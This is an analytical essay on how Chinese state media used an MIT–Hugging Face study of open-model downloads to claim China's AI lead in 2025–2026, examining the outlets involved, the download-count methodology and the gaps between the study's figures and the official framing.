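# How Chinese state media presented China's lead in open-source AI downloads in early 2026

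## Background: open AI models, download counts and China's official media

Open AI models are AI systems that their developers put online for anyone to download and run. American companies dominated downloads until recently. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers from MIT, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and other institutions. It found that Chinese developers overtook American ones in the year to August 2025, with 17.1 percent of downloads worldwide compared with 15.8 percent.

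Two months after the study came out, Wei (2026) cited the figure in *From open source to global solutions*, an article in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. Wei took it as a sign that China's AI industry as a whole had advanced. Other state media and government officials made the same argument through March 2026.

### Weights, open weights and open source

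A large AI model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights step by step, using enormous amounts of text or images, until the outputs are right often enough. Whatever the model has learned about grammar or chemistry is then stored in the weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

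Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further on their own examples to do one job better (fine-tuning). In People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), the reporter Gu Yekai adds that a business saves the expense of training a model from scratch, and that a user with strict privacy rules can keep its data in house. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send in questions and get answers back.

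"Open source" is an older and stricter term. In software, it means that anyone may use, study, modify and share a program, and gets the source code needed to do so. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition, holds that weights alone do not give people those four freedoms, because people cannot tell from the weights how the developer produced them. Its definition for AI therefore requires the weights, the complete code that trains and runs the system, and information about the training data. *OSI AI* (Mitchell, 2024) quotes the requirement that developers describe the data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system."

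That rule does not require developers to release all the training data, and people in the field disagree about whether it should. The Open Source Initiative argues in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that the law often allows developers to train on data, such as medical records, but not to share it, and that a stricter rule would reduce open-source AI to a tiny niche. Young (2026) reports in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI* that many developers still want to see the data before they call a model open source.

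Few well-known models meet even the softer definition. When volunteers tested it, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Grok and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, failed because they lacked required components or because of their licence terms. The Open Source Initiative stresses that these were trial results, not certifications. Young classes DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, the model families that account for most of China's download share, as open-weight, meaning that anyone can get the weights under fairly permissive terms. The gap between "open-weight" and "open-source" is thus common across the industry rather than specific to China. It is also growing. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 and only about 39 percent in 2025.

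Chinese official media usually write "open source" where "open weight" would be more precise. People's Daily openly told its readers in November 2026 that for AI models the term mainly means open weights. The distinction still matters to users, because a company that has downloaded Qwen can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it or check which texts shaped its answers.

### What a download records

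Hugging Face is an American company that runs the Hub, a website where developers can post models and anyone can download them. Longpre and colleagues describe it as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models, with more than two million available. These include chatbots, image generators, speech recognisers and many small models that sort or label text.

Each model on Hugging Face comes as a folder of files, and every request for certain files in that folder counts as a download, according to the company's *Models Download Stats*. By default, the Hub counts requests for a small settings file, not the model's weights. A request for only the file's details also counts, even if the file is not fetched. Files in GGUF, a popular format, count separately, so a person who copies a whole folder of them adds more than one download. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the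 daily figures it gives model owners do not merge repeat downloads by the same user.

All-time download counts have also sometimes fallen from one day to the next. Users posted examples in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a thread on the company's forum. One reply suggested that the company might be correcting or filtering old data, but nobody outside the company could confirm it.

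Download counts are often a weak indication of how much a model is used. A company may download a model once, install it on its own servers and use it to answer questions from millions of customers. Automated scripts can also download a model every day without anyone using it. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, which automatically downloads a small model named OPT-125M in its own software tests, although hardly anyone uses that model.

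They concede that downloads are "at best proxies for real usage", so they clean their data, for example by counting no more than one download per user per day. They still consider the cleaned count the best measure available. That view is plausible for broad shifts over time, because noise distorts percentage shares less than raw totals if it affects every country's models about equally. But the noise may be uneven. Downloads would understate Chinese use if Chinese models reached more of their users through hosting companies than American models did, and would overstate it if automatic scripts downloaded Chinese models disproportionately.

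Totals from different sources are harder still to compare. People's Daily, citing China's industry ministry, reported in November 2026 that Chinese models had passed 10 billion downloads. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads for models from all countries between June 2020 and August 2025. The later date must explain some of the difference. The newspaper did not say how downloads were counted or which websites were included, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from either.

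### The official outlets and their authority

The Chinese Communist Party ultimately directs the country's media, according to State Media Monitor, the Media and Journalism Research Center's database of state-run outlets. A 2018 reform made this more explicit by moving government responsibilities for news publishing into the Party's Central Publicity Department.

*People's Daily* is the outlet closest to the Party leadership. It belongs directly to the Central Committee, the Party's leading body between congresses, and has been the committee's official organ since 1949. State Media Monitor's *People's Daily* (2025) treats it as the place where the Party states its position, rather than one that reports on it. The *People's Daily* press group also owns *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid with more latitude than its parent. *China Daily*, the national English-language newspaper, also comes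 under the Central Committee, which manages it through the publicity department. Its stated purpose is to present China to foreign readers, according to State Media Monitor's *China Daily* (2026). *Qiushi*, whose name means "seeking truth", is the Party's journal of theory and policy.

Xinhua, the state news agency, is formally a government institution of ministerial rank under the State Council, China's cabinet (State Media Monitor, 2026), but its president is a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee. CCTV, the state broadcaster, reaches foreign audiences through its international arm, CGTN (The China Project, *U.S. designates Chinese state media as 'foreign missions'*, 2020).

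The US government regards nearly all of these outlets as extensions of the Chinese state. The State Department's *Designation of Additional Chinese Media Entities as Foreign Missions*, issued in June 2020, raised the number of Chinese media organisations with that status to nine. They include Xinhua, CGTN, *People's Daily*, *Global Times* and the American distributor of *China Daily*, but not *Qiushi*. An organisation meets the legal test if it is "substantially owned or effectively controlled" by a foreign government, as quoted in JURIST's *US State Department designates four more Chinese news organizations as foreign missions* (2020).

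The Party controls *People's Daily*, but the paper's articles differ in official authority. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) ranks them. The highest is the "editorial department article", a rare form reserved for events such as the break with the Soviet Union. Editorials come next, followed by articles under the byline "commentator". All three are written on behalf of the newspaper as an institution and, through it, the Central Committee. Pieces by an "observer" or a "special commentator" carry some official weight. Signed articles and ordinary news reports are not written on the leadership's behalf.

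Godwin and Miller built this ranking to read Chinese warnings in military crises, so it fits an article on AI only loosely. Its upper levels, at least, still applied in 2016, under Xi Jinping, when Miller's *"Core" Leaders, "Authoritative Persons," and Reform Pushback* treated editorials and commentator articles as the paper's authoritative forms. Xinhua has a similar divide between its official releases and its ordinary commentary. The releases, on political meetings and Party policy, give the version the leadership has approved, as Lingua Sinica's *Xinhua News Agency* notes, while the commentary has no such standing.

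Some bylines in China's official media are pen names for institutions. In June 2022 a commentary on the business dealings of officials' families appeared under the name Zhong Zuwen. China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022) explains that the name is a pun on "article of the Organization Department", the Party office in charge of personnel. *Qiushi* uses the byline "Qiu Shi" similarly. Wei Kai, by contrast, is a real person writing under a job title, so the January article is expert opinion that the Party's newspaper chose to print. Its publication there shows that the argument was welcome, but not that the leadership had formally adopted it.

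When several official outlets repeat an argument, the repetition adds little independent support, because they may be working from the same script. SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford research brief, summarises work by Hannah Waight and colleagues on articles that the authorities script centrally for newspapers to reprint. Such articles appeared almost daily in 80 percent of Party newspapers, and their share of front-page articles rose from 7 percent in 2012 to 20 percent in 2021. This does not prove that anyone scripted the coverage of the download figure.

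### CAICT

Wei directs the artificial intelligence institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The ministry regulates and promotes China's telecommunications, electronics and software industries. CAICT advises the ministry, works on technical standards and publishes estimates of the industry's size, some of which Wei uses in the article. The post gives Wei access to data and companies that few outsiders have. It also means that Wei was judging the progress of an industry that CAICT's parent ministry is responsible for promoting.

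### Framing, and the three claims

Framing means choosing what to stress about a fact and how to explain its cause and meaning. If a town library lends 10 percent more books than the year before, the mayor and a local reporter can both give the correct figure but frame it differently. The mayor may credit longer opening hours and speak of a revival in reading, while the reporter may point out that one school borrowed most of the extra books.

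Longpre and colleagues warned against presenting AI development as a contest between nations or companies, and wrote that they did not mean "to reinforce nationalistic narratives". Wei's article uses their download share to support three further claims. Even if the share is accurate, each of those claims needs evidence beyond the figure itself.

- **The lead shows strength across the industry.** Wei reads the 17.1 percent as "a strategic advancement in the overall strength of China's AI industry". Open models are one part of that industry, which also includes closed models, chips, data centres and paying customers.
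- **AI Plus stands behind the rise.** Wei links China's growing reach to this government policy of putting AI to use across the economy and public services, and mentions market demand beside it. To support the claim, the policy would have to have come early enough, and to have changed what the developers of the popular models did.
- **Open releases are giving way to deployment abroad.** In Wei's account, Chinese companies are moving on from leading through open models to installing working systems in foreign factories, cities and power grids. Many of the examples involve drones, sensors and industrial equipment, and whether those sales owe anything to the models that people download from Hugging Face is a separate matter.

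## The People's Daily argument and its spread through official media

Wei makes the case in a short article, which an English-language site run by China Daily republished on 19 January 2026. Besides the three claims about industry strength, AI Plus and deployment abroad, the article includes figures on the industry's size and closes with China's part in making rules for AI.

Official outlets had been reporting the share since November 2025, and China Daily quoted Wei on it a week before that English version came out. As the figure spread, some reporters left out the American share or were vague about the period it covered, and by March a minister was claiming first place without giving any number.

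### Wei's case, step by step

Wei begins with China's 17.1 percent share of downloads but leaves out the American share, so readers learn that China is ahead but not that its lead is 1.3 percentage points. Wei also refers to "large language models", while Longpre and colleagues counted open models in general.

The argument depends mostly on the inference from the share to "overall strength", which Wei does not explain in the article. China Daily came closer to an explanation on 12 January, when Cheng (2026), in *AI prowess redefining business niches*, quoted Wei as saying that the lead is "not a single breakthrough" and comes from sustained investment, open ecosystems and the ability to fit models to real uses on a large scale.

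One can fill in the reasoning as follows. A programmer in Berlin can choose among many free models and try another the next day, so a large Chinese share of downloads means that many people with no stake in China's success found its models worth picking. Producing such a model takes talent, chips, electricity, data and investors willing to fund something the company will give away. A country with several popular model families presumably has all of these in some quantity.

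That argument is decent, and better than the article's bare claim. Its weakest point is the word "several", because Chinese state media reported that most downloads of Chinese models went to DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Two very good developers also need chips and investors, but their success is poor evidence about the thousands of other Chinese AI companies.

Wei next cites CAICT's estimate that China's AI industry exceeded 900 billion yuan (about $129 billion) in 2024, 24 percent more than a year earlier. Wei also writes that the country had more than 5,300 AI companies by September 2025, 15 percent of the world total. If these figures are right, the popular models come from a large and fast-growing industry, which makes Wei's reading of the download share more plausible.

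Estimates of the industry's size vary widely. On 13 January CCID Think Tank, another institute under the industry ministry, published its outlook for the year, *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026). The outlook gives the same 900 billion yuan and 5,300 companies, but attributes both figures to the ministry and dates both to September 2025, whereas Wei gives the yuan figure for 2024. Cheng cites the consultancy CCID, which put the industry at 398.5 billion yuan in 2025, less than half of CAICT's figure for the year before. Two months later the industry minister gave more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025. These gaps are too wide for growth to explain, so the estimates must differ in which businesses they include in "the AI industry". The company count also gives a start-up with five employees the same weight as Huawei.

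Wei then argues that China's influence abroad, which used to come mainly from open-source contributions, now comes increasingly from AI in practical use. Chinese companies started with internet applications and have moved into city management, energy, transport, logistics and advanced manufacturing. They used to offer single apps and now offer packages of algorithms, platforms and software built for a particular industry. These packages bring in much more money than open-source downloads. A factory owner can download Qwen and run it on the factory's own machines without paying Alibaba, but one who orders an inspection system pays for equipment, installation and probably years of maintenance.

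Wei describes these as stages and does not claim that the free models brought in the paying customers. *China's AI push finds footprint worldwide* (Cheng, 2026) gave figures that seem to conflict with the idea that applications are now taking the lead. Alongside CAICT's estimate of the industry's size, it reported that revenue had risen 54 percent in basic infrastructure, 18 percent in models and only 13 percent in industry applications. Wei left out that breakdown. It covers the whole industry, so applications sold abroad may still have grown faster.

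Wei uses the AI Plus policy to explain the move into applications, calling the two "closely linked". Wei writes that companies, driven by official support and market demand, learned through long practice to fit AI into real working environments. In the strongest version of this argument, the government urges factories, hospitals and city authorities to adopt AI, suppliers find out there what breaks, and they then sell the tested product abroad.

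That mechanism does not explain why programmers elsewhere download DeepSeek. Wei never credits AI Plus with the 17.1 percent, but someone reading quickly from the first paragraph to the fourth could easily get that impression.

Wei's examples come from four continents. Chinese companies combine AI with networked sensors to manage resources and security in Saudi Arabia's NEOM development and the Smart Dubai programme. Electronics and car-parts factories in Vietnam and Thailand use Chinese systems that inspect products by camera and predict when machines will need maintenance. Drones with AI vision watch for forest fires and check power lines in southern Europe and Latin America, where Wei reports that response times have fallen from hours to minutes. Small farmers in Africa and South Asia get diagnoses of crop pests and diseases on their phones. Only the photo captions name suppliers (the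 drone maker DJI and the medical equipment maker United Imaging), and Wei connects none of the examples to an open model.

Wei finally argues that China helps to write the rules for AI as well as building it. The main evidence is a resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building, which China proposed and the UN General Assembly adopted at its 78th session. Wei takes the adoption as international recognition of China's approach. Although this argument has little to do with downloads, it affects how the rest of the article reads. Foreign governments might see a growing Chinese share of their AI markets as a threat, but Wei presents it as help for remote communities and poorer countries from a state that favours cooperation.

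### "Strategic advancement" and "systemic upgrade"

Wei's central phrase appears in two English versions. In the People's Daily article, the share reflects a "strategic advancement", while in China Daily on 12 January, the same data reflect "a systemic upgrade in China's overall AI capabilities". The claims differ slightly, since "strategic" suggests that China's position relative to other countries has changed, and "systemic" suggests that many parts of the industry have improved together.

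The two versions of the central phrase may be translations of one Chinese sentence. At least one other line of Wei's also appears in two similar versions. People's Daily says Chinese companies are "propelling the intelligent transformation of local industrial chains", while Cheng quotes Wei in China Daily as saying that they are "enabling the intelligent upgrade of local industrial chains". Either way, both versions of the central phrase contain the word "overall", and the argument depends more on that word than on the adjective before it.

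Talk of systems was common in official writing that month. On 5 January a People's Daily (2026) article on innovation, which opened with Xi Jinping's New Year address, described Chinese innovation as moving from individual breakthroughs to stronger capability across the system. This description covered quantum technology and spaceflight as well as AI. CAICT's annual report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), calls the past year's AI development worldwide "systemic" in its preface and treats open source as a key force in making the technology widely available. Wei's conclusion was therefore already in circulation, and the download share may have illustrated it more than it led Wei to it.

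Wei's article appears to be the main one, and perhaps the only one, in which People's Daily used the 17.1 percent figure as evidence between January and March 2026. The newspaper reached much the same conclusion without that figure in Gu and Lu's article on patents that year, *China becomes world's largest holder of AI patents*, which also said that China's "overall strength" in AI kept growing. Gu and Lu cited China's 60 percent share of the world's AI patents, more than 6,000 companies and 602 million domestic users of generative AI, and gave open-source models only half a sentence.

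Other official papers did not use the figure either. On 20 January Science and Technology Daily published a long account of China's AI rise, which Huanqiu republished as *“中国速度”点亮世界AI版图*. It cited the stock-market listings of the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and of several chip designers, and a hospital tool that had helped doctors find pancreatic cancers. It also quoted a researcher at a government institute who said that most of the algorithms in use still rest on foreign frameworks, which Wei's article does not acknowledge.

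### From the Financial Times to China Daily

On 28 November 2025, Huanqiu, the Chinese-language news site linked to Global Times, relayed a Financial Times report on the study in *研究:中国开源人工智能模型全球下载份额首超美国* (Sihan, 2025). Sihan put the Chinese share at 17 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for American companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. The article specified that the share referred to *new* open models from Chinese teams, a detail that later versions left out. Sihan repeated the British paper's contrast between Chinese openness and the closed approach of most big American companies, and drew no conclusion about China's industry as a whole.

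A day earlier, CGTN had gone further. Its *China overtakes U.S. in global open-source AI model market* gave both shares and named DeepSeek and Qwen as the source of most Chinese downloads. It also included comments by Ni Guangnan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who called China the world's largest provider of open large models. Citing an American report that CGTN did not name, Ni said that 80 percent of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models. The item linked all this to the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's economic programme for 2026 to 2030. It appeared about seven weeks before the English version of Wei's article.

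After that, China Daily published much of the English-language coverage repeating the argument, mostly by one reporter, Cheng Yu. Cheng's 12 January article opens with an audio producer in New York who clones his own voice with software from MiniMax, a Shanghai company. Cheng calls open-source AI one of the clearest signals that Chinese firms have become "structural contributors" to innovation, and gives both countries' download shares. Cheng also attributes to the study the claim that two models, DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, made up nearly 30 percent of global use of open language models. This must be a different measure from the download share, which was 17.1 percent for all Chinese models together.

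Cheng attributes the rise to "policy design", particularly the national AI plan of 2017, and does not mention AI Plus. Cheng also reports that Zhipu, one of the two start-ups profiled, earned only 11.6 percent of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2025, a useful corrective to the article's theme.

Cheng's article of 23 January, published eleven days later, gives AI Plus more prominence, placing it "at the center of this expansion", and reuses Wei's examples from the Gulf and Southeast Asia. It opens with young programmers in a converted warehouse outside Nairobi, who are building an app around a model that recognises crop disease from a photograph. Cheng presents them as part of a wider turn to Chinese models in Africa, where Alibaba and Huawei have been promoting open models to start-ups. This links free models to a business abroad, which Wei's examples do not do. The article also moves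 the download share near the end and drops the American figure.

Cheng also names a cause that Wei does not mention, the US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. The experts Cheng cites say these restrictions have hurt access to hardware but pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less of it. If they are right, American policy explains some of the appeal of Chinese models, which fits poorly with an account centred on AI Plus.

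On 12 January Cheng wrote, without attributing the words to anyone, that Chinese companies were "exporting models, platforms and increasingly, entire industrial solutions". The 23 January article quoted Wei using nearly identical words. Cheng may have been paraphrasing an earlier statement by Wei, but either way the newspaper and the official are not independent sources for the claim.

The website of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, reposted the first article as China Daily text on 19 January. On 28 January it carried a reworked China Daily version of the second, which restored the American share and the "nearly 30 percent" claim. Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, is among the organisation's founders.

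In February, state media focused less on the download figure and more on policy. A China Daily article on 12 February credited "policy guidance" and other state support and rules with nurturing a resilient AI industry. It also said that China does not develop AI "to engage in unchecked global competition", which fits poorly with reports about overtaking the United States.

### The minister and the work report

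A government minister made the claim in March, during the "two sessions", the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body. Li Lecheng, who heads MIIT, said on 5 March that Chinese companies' open-source models rank first in the world in downloads and make AI cheaper and easier to adopt, according to Xinhua's *China's AI ecosystem leads global adoption, powers innovation drive* (2026). Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that the models held first place "over the past year".

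Neither dispatch includes a percentage, a source or the name of a download site. Li may have been referring to the MIT–Hugging Face study, though its data end in August 2025 and so no longer covered the past year by March. Alternatively, the ministry may have had newer data. Li's statement carries more official weight than Wei's article because a minister speaks for the ministry, but it gives outsiders much less to check.

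Li also updated the industry figures behind Wei's argument. Besides the 1.2 trillion yuan, the minister reported more than 6,200 AI companies and said that over 30 percent of manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI. Xinhua reported Li's claim alongside usage figures from OpenRouter. To support the idea of strength across a whole system, it also quoted Luigi Gambardella, head of the Brussels-based association ChinaEU, who said that Chinese companies were showing "integrated architectures" rather than isolated breakthroughs.

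The Government Work Report, the government's annual statement of what it has done and what it plans, went to the legislature the same day. It has more authority than any newspaper article. Jiang (2026) reported in *China leads global AI development with its open-weight models* (China Daily, 10 March) that the draft promised support for open-source AI communities and for "building a vibrant open-source ecosystem". The draft also called for a wider AI Plus initiative, faster uptake of AI agents, large-scale commercial use in key sectors and new clusters of computing power.

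The passages that official media quoted state the government's intention to make open source a policy aim for 2026. A promise made in March 2026 cannot have caused downloads in a period that ended in August 2025.

Jiang's article is the most careful of the China Daily pieces. It gives the period as August 2024 to August 2025, prints both shares, and attributes most of the Chinese downloads to DeepSeek and Qwen. It also cites Microsoft's estimate, from an Associated Press report, that DeepSeek had a market share of 11 to 14 percent in several African countries. Most of the article is an interview with Wang Jian, who directs Zhejiang Lab and founded Alibaba's cloud business.

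Wang prefers the term "open weights" and adds a point missing from Wei's article, that releasing weights is a more expensive gift than releasing code. Code takes mainly a programmer's effort, while weights require huge spending on computing and electricity, and anyone who downloads them benefits from that spending for free. Wang also considers it too simple to treat AI as a race between China and the United States, and prefers to ask which country contributes more to the world. The interview still ran under a headline that put China in the lead. Wang also has an interest in the matter, because Alibaba develops one of the two model families behind the figure.

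On 12 March Cheng returned to the subject in a feature on AI in daily life, *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (Cheng, 2026). It repeats both shares and Wei's January remarks without mentioning that they were two months old. The "nearly 30 percent" claim, which had referred to last year, now refers to "this year". The examples no longer include NEOM but still include Smart Dubai.

The versions differ as follows in how they present the figure.

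| Date | Source | China | United States | Period given | Models named with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Nov 2025 | CGTN | 17.1% | 15.8% | past year | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| 28 Nov 2025 | Sihan, Huanqiu | 17% | 15.8% | past year, new models | none |
| 12 Jan 2026 | Cheng, China Daily | 17.1% | 15.8% | past year | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 |
| 19 Jan 2026 | Wei, People's Daily | 17.1% | not given | past year | none |
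| 23 Jan 2026 | Cheng, China Daily | 17.1% | not given | past year | none |
| 28 Jan 2026 | China Daily, reworked | 17.1% | 15.8% | past year | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | Minister Li, in Xinhua | "first" | not given | past year | none |
| 10 Mar 2026 | Jiang, China Daily | 17.1% | 15.8% | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| 12 Mar 2026 | Cheng, China Daily | 17.1% | 15.8% | past year | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 |

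Most official reports printed the American share, so there was no general effort to hide how narrow the lead was. Its omission from People's Daily still matters because Wei drew a larger conclusion from China's share than the news reports did. The nine versions provide little more evidence than one would, because eight rely on the same study and the ninth names no source. Cheng wrote three of the nine, and both officials who support the claim, Wei and Li, belong to the industry ministry's system.

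Commentary in Chinese was bolder than Wei in some respects and more cautious in others. In March, Huanqiu's *中国AI的当下与未来*, an essay on the present and future of Chinese AI, called the download lead a historic overtaking and a sign of the rise of a new pole of "intelligent civilisation". It also conceded that China's chips were a generation behind.

Later that month, Global Times published a discussion among three scholars, Li, Zhang and Wang, in *环球圆桌对话:以开源AI之“水”促世界共享智能红利*. Li Zheng of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations wrote that the United States had the advantage in frontier innovation. Li Zheng also adopted a comparison from the press that Americans treat AI like oil, to be extracted and controlled, while China treats it like water, which should flow into every trade. On this view, open releases and AI Plus belong together because both spread the technology. This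 argument is more modest than Wei's and easier to defend, because China can be good at spreading AI without leading in its development.

### People's Daily in November 2026

Over the following months the newspaper turned to other numbers, and by April it was citing tokens, the word fragments that providers count to measure how much text a model processes. Wang and Li opened *Chinese large AI models gain widespread global use* with an engineer at an American start-up who used a Chinese model to finish half a day's work in under 30 minutes. Tokens suited the argument better than downloads did because they measure how much a model is used.

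On 2 June, People's Daily published a commentary on open source under the byline He Yin, a pen name it uses for its views on international affairs. *开源之路，通向的是创新与共赢* (2026) argues that open source leads to innovation and shared gains. A commentary under the paper's own pen name has more authority than Wei's signed article, so the theme had gained some standing by June.

The download total also spread. On 28 January, a Guiyang newspaper's outlook on AI trends, *中国AI发展趋势前瞻* (2026), already put cumulative downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reported that an MIIT official gave the same figure on 20 July, and People's Daily was still using it in November.

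A Securities Daily columnist took the 10 billion downloads as proof of wide recognition abroad in *中国开源大模型如何真正实现“价值出海”？* (2026), which People's Daily Online republished on 30 June. But the headline is a question about how Chinese open models can "truly" turn that into value overseas, which suggests that the columnist did not think the downloads were enough to show they had done so.

Open source was again a theme at the World Internet Conference's November summit in Wuzhen. People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型凭啥全球“圈粉”？* (2026), on why Chinese open models win fans around the world, described a new exhibition hall there that displayed DeepSeek and Qwen. Gu Yekai's longer article followed on 21 November. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026) ran in a series on "new forms of the smart economy", a phrase from the March work report. Xinhua's website reposted it as People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次*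 (2026), adding the 10 billion downloads to the headline.

Gu reaches a conclusion similar to Wei's but omits the 17.1 percent figure and any comparison with an American download share. Gu relies instead on OpenRouter's weekly token counts, the ministry's download total and a remark by Huang Qi, Party secretary of a state research institute, that Chinese models lead in both downloads and derivative models. None of these depends on a study whose data were by then more than a year old.

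Gu also explains the success differently, saying that Chinese models have become more competitive because people use them widely and, above all, because developers keep improving the underlying technology. Gu cites DeepSeek's work on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and so cost less to run, and a new attention mechanism in Moonshot's Kimi K3 that lowers the cost of processing long texts. Gu uses officials as sources of data and comment but does not name AI Plus as a cause. In that respect, the November article gives less credit to policy than Wei did in January.

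Its examples also fit the claim better. The display maker BOE built its factory model on Chinese open models and uses it to catch defects on the production line. In Singapore, developers built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. Both examples show what was built with open models, a connection Wei does not establish for the drones and smart-city projects. Only the Singapore example is from abroad, however. Gu also answers an objection that Wei does not address, that a company cannot survive on free products, by saying that developers can charge for running models in the cloud, for agent platforms and for fine-tuning.

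The Chinese text also reports that in June the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese hardware. A Meituan manager says this proved that large-scale training on domestic equipment is feasible. This is probably the article's most relevant evidence for a claim about the strength of a whole industry, because American export controls restrict China's access to chips. The English version that People's Daily published six days later omits this passage.

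## What the MIT–Hugging Face study counted and how its authors read it

The 17.1 percent in Wei's article covers only downloads of models uploaded to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. A download counts for China only if the organisation that uploaded the model has its headquarters there, and more than half of the downloads in the comparison are not attributed to any country. China led the United States under these rules, but by so little that other reasonable rules could reverse the lead or make it much larger.

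### From the logs to the count

Hugging Face shows the public each model's downloads for the past 30 days. To cover the whole history, Longpre and colleagues used weekly totals from June 2020, when the company's internal records begin, to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face.

The researchers counted at most one download of each model per user per day, so a server that fetches the same model every ten minutes adds one download a day instead of 144. That server still adds 365 downloads a year, as many as 365 people who each download the model once. The researchers also dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, since hardly anyone but the developer uses those. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face but only 2.4 percent of the downloads, leaving 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

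The rule that matters most for comparing countries is that a download counts only if it took place within a year of the model's creation. The authors describe the cutoff slightly differently for the table that contains the 17.1 percent figure, which they say covers models created between August 2024 and August 2025. A model from September 2024 therefore had almost a year to collect downloads, while one from July 2025 had a few weeks.

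"Creation" seems to mean the date of upload, so an old model can count as new if someone uploads it again. This presumably explains why two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, rank among the ten most downloaded models of the year.

The authors assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters, which they looked up by hand on its website. A model that Google's engineers built in Zurich would count as American. Groups that exist mainly online, or in several countries without a main office, went into a separate category. Individual users were not assigned a country, to protect their privacy.

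### Where the downloads went

The table gives each group's percentage of downloads for the whole period and for the year that official media cite. The last column leaves out downloads not assigned to a country.

| Uploader | June 2020 to Aug 2025 | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | Same year, countries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7 | 33.8 | – |
| International or online groups | 11.3 | 23.8 | – |
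| China | 6.3 | 17.1 | 40.3 |
| United States | 27.5 | 15.8 | 37.3 |
| United Kingdom | 5.7 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| India | 0.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| France | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Other countries | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

Unaffiliated users and international or online groups together account for 57.6 percent of the year's downloads, 44 times the 1.3-point gap between China and the United States. Among the remaining 42.4 percent, China has about 40 percent and the United States about 37. It is correct to give each country's share of all downloads or of this remainder, and in both cases Chinese organisations had about 8 percent more downloads than American ones.

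A small difference in who made the unassigned models could change the order. If people in the United States made 12 percent of those models, weighted by downloads, and people in China made 9 percent, the United States would lead by 22.7 percent to 22.3. If the 12 and 9 percent shares were swapped, China's lead would more than double. The authors did not try to find out where individual users live, so nobody can tell from the study which case is closer to the truth.

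India's row shows why national shares need careful reading. Its 3.4 percent equals, to the decimal, the share of a single uploader called strangerzonehf. The researchers' annotated dataset on Hugging Face lists this account as an Indian community group, and its listed models are add-ons that make FLUX, a German image generator, produce images in a particular style. Few people would take that as an advance in the overall strength of India's AI industry. China's share reflects far more substantial work, since DeepSeek and Alibaba train large models of their own, but the table does not distinguish between the two kinds of work.

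### The one-year rule

China's lead applies only to downloads of recent uploads in one year. Since 2020, American organisations have had more than four times as many downloads as Chinese ones, even under the one-year rule.

The study covers only recent models because raw download counts favour models from before 2023, which old software keeps fetching automatically. Without a cut-off, a ranking for 2025 would partly measure which models programmers wrote into their scripts years ago.

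The rule also removes some downloads that represent real use. A company may run its internal search on BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, and have no reason to replace it. The rule removes that company's downloads along with those from idle scripts. In the original paper, Longpre and colleagues blamed outdated software for the surplus of old downloads in general. In a later revision, which they submitted anonymously to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they blamed it only for "many of these downloads".

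In the revision, the authors also tested the rule by redrawing their charts with no age limit and with a six-month limit. With no limit, BERT, OpenAI's image model CLIP and similar older models still account for much of the downloads in the later years. With the six-month limit, the main pattern is the same but sharper. Downloads spread out over more developers during the boom in image generators, then become more concentrated again in 2025. The authors kept one year as a compromise.

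These tests support the trend towards concentration, but they are less useful for ranking countries because the authors give no national percentages for either alternative. BERT and CLIP are American, so lifting the limit would raise the American share and could well return the United States to first place. A shorter limit would probably favour whoever had the most popular recent releases, which in 2025 often meant DeepSeek and Qwen. The authors did not run similar tests on their other choices, such as the daily limit per user or the use of headquarters.

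A one-year limit is sensible for measuring what developers have recently been choosing, but it leaves out too much to show which country's models the world's software runs on.

### Two developers and one model

DeepSeek's account received 9.6 percent of the year's downloads and Qwen's received 4.6 percent. Together they made up 14.2 percent of downloads, or about 83 percent of China's share. The other Chinese organisations on the site, including Tencent and ByteDance, made up the remaining 2.9 percentage points.

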